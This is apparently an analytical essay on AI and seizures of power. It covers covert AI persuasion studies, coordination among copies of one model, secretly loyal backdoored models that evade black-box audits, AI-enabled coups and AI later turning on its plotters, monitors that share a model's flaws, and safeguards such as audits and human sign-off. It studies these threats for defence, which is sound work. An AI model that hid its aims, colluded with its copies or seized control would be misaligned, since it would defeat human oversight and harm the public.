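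Covert persuasion failed partly because it had few chances to work. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the chatbot mention the policy. But people whose usual topics gave the chatbot the most openings saw more than twice as many arguments as those whose topics gave it the fewest, and their views shifted no more. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

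A ministry's AI assistant would have many more opportunities to persuade, because officials would ask it about the ministry's own business every day. But extra exposure brought no benefit, which suggests that more opportunities alone would not be enough. Deciding which facts and options a minister sees may be a more powerful influence than argument, but none of these experiments tested an adviser that does this.

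A moderate advantage in persuasion can grow when a few people decide by majority, as in the earlier example of a council of five. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with at most 34% for any group of human persuaders. If all five members of a committee started out opposed and each changed sides independently at these rates, the AI would win a majority 46% of the time and a human persuader at most 22%. If the decision had to be unanimous, the AI would succeed only 2.5% of the time.

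These rates would probably be lower among ministers or generals, who have more to lose. Some people in the study might also have changed their answers anyway, and real committee members talk to one another.

### Discipline and copies of one model

Many copies of one AI model could avoid much of the mistrust that breaks human plots. They share the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model responds, so they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. A copy has nothing obvious to gain by betraying the others. It could also predict what they would do by working out what it would do itself. This would help with the coordination problem that makes officers hesitate in a coup.

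The earlier calculation about secrecy assumed that each plotter decides independently whether to inform. With copies, that assumption could be badly wrong, as these illustrative figures show:

| Group of 100 | Chance that nobody gives the plan away |
| --- | --- |
| People, each with an independent 5% chance of informing | 0.6% |
| Copies that all make the same choice, with a 5% chance that it is to inform | 95% |
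| The same copies, each also with an independent 1% chance of a visible mistake | 35% |

AI agents have already coordinated with each other. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined in an unauthorised attack on another company.

The last row of the table shows one limit. Even copies that never betray one another can make mistakes, and more copies mean more chances for someone to notice. Institutions can also record everything their AI systems write and do, while no government can record all of its officers' private conversations.

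Copies that share weights also share flaws, so a check that catches one copy will probably catch the others. An institution can run the same model through thousands of staged situations before giving it any responsibility, and a single disloyal act is a reason to distrust every copy. A general cannot rehearse a coup with duplicates of his colonels to find out who would join. Staged tests are less useful, though, if the model can tell them apart from real work.

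Copies may also disagree about whether it is time to act, because each has its own instructions and has read different documents. Their aims might conflict too. For example, if training gave the model the aim of making its assigned project succeed, copies working for rival departments would be competitors. If a plan took years, the institution would probably replace the model with a newer one, which might not share its aims.

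Discipline also helps a group less when its members hold no positions of authority. A hundred loyal colonels have soldiers under their command, but a hundred loyal copies of an AI can do only what their access allows, unless the institution has already replaced its staff with them.

### When the defenders have similar AI

Much of the benefit of extra skill disappears if the other side becomes more skilled too. In the illustrative model of skill, an extra four standard deviations raised a 5% chance of success to 28%. If the defenders gained three standard deviations at the same time, and their skill counted equally, the chance would rise only to 8%. Grace imagines "incredible virtual prosecutors" facing equally good defence attorneys, and the results staying much the same.

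For persuasion, this depends on the audience hearing both sides. A minister who consults one AI in private hears no one argue against it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everybody uses the best models, the companies that build them could influence the result by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

An attacker has the advantage of choosing when to act. AI could reduce this advantage by letting defenders keep watch all the time. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI systems with short-term goals to monitor other AIs and protect computer networks. But even an immediate warning is of limited use if the people who must act on it take a week to agree.

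The advantage in discipline could be the hardest to remove, because the defenders' AI might be another copy of the same model. If the model has hidden aims, the copy meant to report the others may share them. A monitor from a different developer would be less likely to share them, but developers train their models on similar data and in similar ways, so it could still have some of the same faults.

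The defenders also hold the offices, so they can ignore an AI adviser, withdraw its access or switch it off, as long as they notice the danger in time and can still run the institution without it.

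## Could AI remove the conditions that make seizures of power fail?

An institution can switch off its AI only while it still has people who can do the work. If AI systems had replaced most of a country's soldiers and officials, someone trying to seize power would no longer need those people's cooperation.

Soldiers' cooperation has often decided whether an attempt to seize power succeeds. In Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024, for example, the leaders could not rely on their soldiers to use force. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group of people who rely on AI for work that once needed many people.

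The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons development and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers. It doesn't assume exceptional political skill, and Forethought, a research organisation, considers it unclear how far AI will surpass people at strategy and persuasion. Robots with the abilities of ordinary soldiers would be enough to change a coup if they never refused an order.

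### Three risk factors

The first risk is AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. A president is often the formal head of the army, so even people who aren't planning a coup might think it reasonable to build military robots that obey the president. Forethought imagines developers who train such robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when they conflict. Commanders may not want a weapon to decide for itself which orders are illegal, and there may be no time to argue about it during a war.

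AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought is most worried about senior executives at AI companies. Once AI does most of a company's research, an executive might need no human accomplices, and disloyal systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors until the army was using some of them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that foreign enemies could hack an automated army. Such a hack could give them control of the army, whereas most attacks would only weaken it.

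The third risk is that a few people gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Rising costs, faster research by companies already in the lead, or a government decision to centralise development could leave very few organisations able to build them. Those organisations' security rules might keep most employees from using the strongest models but exempt the people at the top. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because outside auditors would have weaker tools than the people they were checking.

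Some evidence suggests that hidden loyalties are possible. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three sizes of an openly available model to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage users with extreme views to act on them, even violently, when this would help that politician, and to behave like normal assistants otherwise. They showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

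Lamerton and Roger then audited the models using only prompts and replies. Five standard techniques found nothing when the auditor did not know which politician the model was trained to favor. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17% of attempts. An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found the planted examples, but its precision fell as they became rarer. The models were fairly small and their loyalty was narrow, and encouraging an extremist is much simpler than secretly running a ministry for someone else's benefit.

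A model can also favour its owner without anyone planning it. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said it had not intended this.

### What would happen to the obstacles?

Most coup plotters need many officers to join them. In the global game described earlier, with *c* at 0.6, a coup succeeds if it needs less than 40% of the armed forces to join. Machines that always obey the plotters have the same effect as officers who committed themselves in advance. Machines that always refuse to join make a coup harder, because a larger share of the human officers must then join, and each of them knows it.

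| Share of the force that is automated | Strongest government that falls if the machines obey the plotters | If the machines refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Nine tenths | 0.94 | 0.04 |

Automation could therefore make coups much easier or much harder, depending on whom the machines obey. The model treats all units as equally important, but some matter more than others. Forethought points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep the rest of the army from intervening, so plotters might need only a small part of the army to be automated.

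AI could also reduce the risk of betrayal. In the earlier example, a plot of 20 people, each with a 5% chance of informing, had a 36% chance of staying secret. If AI did the work of 18 of them, that chance would rise to 90%. But AI systems leave records, and if outside reviewers had a 60% chance of recognising the plan from them, the chance of secrecy would fall back to 36%.

Machines have no careers or lives to protect, so they would not need to wait to see which side was winning. The remaining human officers would still need to, and AI could mislead them about which side that was. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters gain control of an AI adviser that most of an army uses and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. This resembles the false claims of victory that Singh describes, and officers might trust a familiar adviser more than a stranger on the radio.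 But the deception might fail if the president could still reach the public, as Erdoğan did in 2016.

Rulers have usually had to accept less competent subordinates to get loyal ones, but obedient AI could be both competent and loyal. AI could also help rulers make fuller use of powers they already have. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to enforce every law, so cheap AI labour would make it easier to prosecute opponents selectively, even without robot soldiers.

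### Would the plotters stay in charge?

An AI acting for itself would start in a weaker position than a president or a chief executive using AI. A president can order officials to give an AI system access to files or put it in charge of equipment, and many will comply because the president has authority over them. An AI with its own aims would have to get that access by deception, persuasion or hacking.

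A human coup could give an AI the access it lacked. Forethought warns that plotters might unwittingly rely on AI that only pretends to share their aims. If their coup succeeded, the AI could later seize power from them. By then the soldiers and officials who might have resisted it would be gone, and the new ruler would depend on it for information. The AI would have to deceive only a few people instead of thousands.

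The risk that an AI would turn against the plotters using it depends on the AI having hidden aims of its own. Plotters would have strong reasons to check for such aims, but they could not easily ask independent auditors to help without revealing the plot. A ruler who replaced all his generals with copies of one model would be safe from rival generals, but if the model turned against him, he would have no other force to call on.

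*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that hidden loyalties to people are easier to defend against than an AI's own hidden aims. It estimates that there are only about 25 high-priority suspects whom a model might secretly serve, so auditors could test for each of them. The plotter also has to instruct the AI, probably in ordinary language that a monitor could read. Models from different companies are unlikely to serve the same person, so they could check one another, whereas the same training flaw could give all of them bad aims.

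Lamerton and Roger's experiment weakens the first argument, because auditors usually missed the loyalty even when they knew whose name to look for. The argument about cross-checking is stronger, but it only works if several companies have similarly capable models. According to the LessWrong post itself, one company will more likely than not pull ahead of the others.

### Losing control without a plot

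People could also lose control without anyone trying to take it from them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens can vote and partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to care what citizens wanted.

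Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can neglect citizens more easily because they depend less on taxes. But even with oil money, the Shah of Iran still needed soldiers, and he fell after many of them stopped supporting him. Automating the security forces might therefore matter more than replacing taxpayers.

Each step towards this outcome could seem sensible. An army might adopt AI because its rivals have, and a ministry might do so because AI is cheaper and faster than hiring staff. A ruler may also like that AI officials never build a following of their own. Politicians might increasingly ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections would continue but have less effect on what the government did. People would have no strong reason to resist any single step, just as with a ruler's small grabs for power, and in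 this case there might be no ruler for them to oppose.

Delegation to AI could leave people with little influence over the result, even if the systems had no hidden aims and did exactly what each user asked. It could also make a coup easier, because each human official it replaced would be one fewer person whose cooperation a plotter needed.

The argument is mostly about incentives, and nobody has yet measured how strong they are. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Institutions might also stop delegating once they saw the harm. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies profiting from automation could use their growing wealth to influence the government and public opinion. A ministry that kept trained staff could take its work back from AI early on, but that would become harder as those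 staff retired.

### How close are these conditions?

People still control most physical force. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the United States was still setting up a command for autonomous warfare, two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it. No large army could yet fight without human soldiers, so scenarios in which robots replace them remain some way off.

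But armies have strong reasons to automate more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that an arms race will push commanders to replace human operators with faster and perhaps cheaper systems. It suggests that countries might do best to insist that their adversaries keep people in control.

Existing rules may not slow this down much. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) writes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, which makes any limit on them harder to enforce.

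Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions can limit what AI does, but they may also overestimate how willing institutions are to do so. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) cites an old prediction that society would reject autonomous agents until someone could make them safe, and concludes that it "has not borne out". However, the fact that companies let agents write software does not show that armies would let them command troops.

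Rivals with equally good AI would also be an obstacle to plotters. Forethought accepts that taking over a country would still be hard if everyone had the same capabilities, but worries that access will become concentrated. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes it as deeply uncertain whether AI could give one state lasting dominance over others, because that state would have to limit retaliation to a level it could tolerate. The threat of retaliation protects countries from one another much better than it protects citizens from their own government. Foreign governments might impose sanctions over a self-coup, as the United States threatened to do in Guatemala, but they are very unlikely to start a nuclear war over it.

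### Would AI refuse?

AI systems could preserve the old check on power if they refused illegal orders, as soldiers sometimes do. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes Claude as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have needed. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help with them, even if Anthropic asks. It must never help with the most severe and flagrant attempts. In less obvious cases, Claude has to judge whether the process is fair and open, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold the people involved to account.

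These rules restrict Claude's own actions but do not require it to stop someone else's coup, and some of Anthropic's specialised models do not fully fit the document. A piece in Lawfare objects that a political constitution protects the ruled by limiting their ruler's power, which is not the purpose of Anthropic's document. A company that writes such rules can also change them and train its next model differently.

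Governments could instead require AI to follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. However, the law was written for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many offences depend on intent, a concept that is hard to apply to an AI.

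Law-following AI would also do more to stop a sudden coup than a gradual consolidation of power. In El Salvador, an AI that accepted court rulings would have had no reason to object when Bukele's new judges let him run again. Forethought points out that if AI systems always deferred to a court, the court could seize power. People obey courts today partly because they could stop if the rulings became absurd. But if AI could decide when a ruling is absurd, someone might persuade it that a coup is lawful.

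A dispute in 2026 tested whether an AI supplier could refuse a government's terms. ASIS International's *Legal Report* says that in January Hegseth called for all Pentagon AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. According to Rosen (2026), Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and on 4 March the Pentagon formally notified the company that it was a supply chain risk. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports that federal judge Rita Lin found that the government had not adequately justified the blacklisting. The court protected Anthropic, but a government can still look for another supplier that will accept its terms.

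### Which conditions would the safeguards preserve?

| Safeguard | Condition it preserves | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several suppliers | No single builder controls most of the machines | They may all rely on the same underlying model |
| Shared access | Others can match and expose the plotters | Dangerous abilities spread more widely |
| Audits | Plotters risk discovery | Auditors may lack access to the training data |
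| Law-following AI | Illegal orders can meet refusal | Rulers can change the law or the judges |
| Human sign-off | Several people must agree | A leader may choose who signs |

Using several suppliers protects an army against a coup only if the coup needs machines from more than one of them. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of delivering machines with a hidden loyalty. With one supplier, there is a 10% chance that all of the army's machines are disloyal. If three suppliers each provide a third, the chance that at least two deliver disloyal machines is about 3%, and even then the machines from each may serve different people. But the chance that at least one supplier delivers disloyal machines rises to 27%. If a third of the machines were enough for a coup, three suppliers would make the army less safe than one. Forethought adds that the suppliers need to use AI from different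 companies, or one company could still subvert them all.

Shared access to AI would preserve rivals' ability to resist, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe. Forethought therefore recommends different rules for different abilities. It would make strategic advice widely available, give hacking abilities first to people who defend critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research without publishing the results.

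Audits would preserve the risk of betrayal that human plots have always faced. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that talking to a finished model is not enough to uncover a hidden aim. Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code used to build it. Audits would do little against gradual delegation, though, because there may be no hidden aim to find.

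Requiring human approval is the most direct way to keep a leader dependent on other people's cooperation. Officers could each command a small group of machines, or any large operation could require approval from several officials. If three officials each had an independent 20% chance of approving an illegal order, the chance of all three approving it would be under 1%. That protection largely disappears if a leader appoints all three for their loyalty. Officials also need to understand what they are approving, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that human review may come to depend on AI.

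A leader could try to remove any of these safeguards before seizing power. Forethought replies that other powerful people would resist losing their influence, but this depends on people recognising the danger early and acting together. The French assembly recognised the danger from Louis-Napoléon but could not agree on how to stop him. Forethought also argues that many leaders might never make an attempt if no easy opportunity arose. This may be too hopeful, since rival armed forces do not seem to deter coup attempts.
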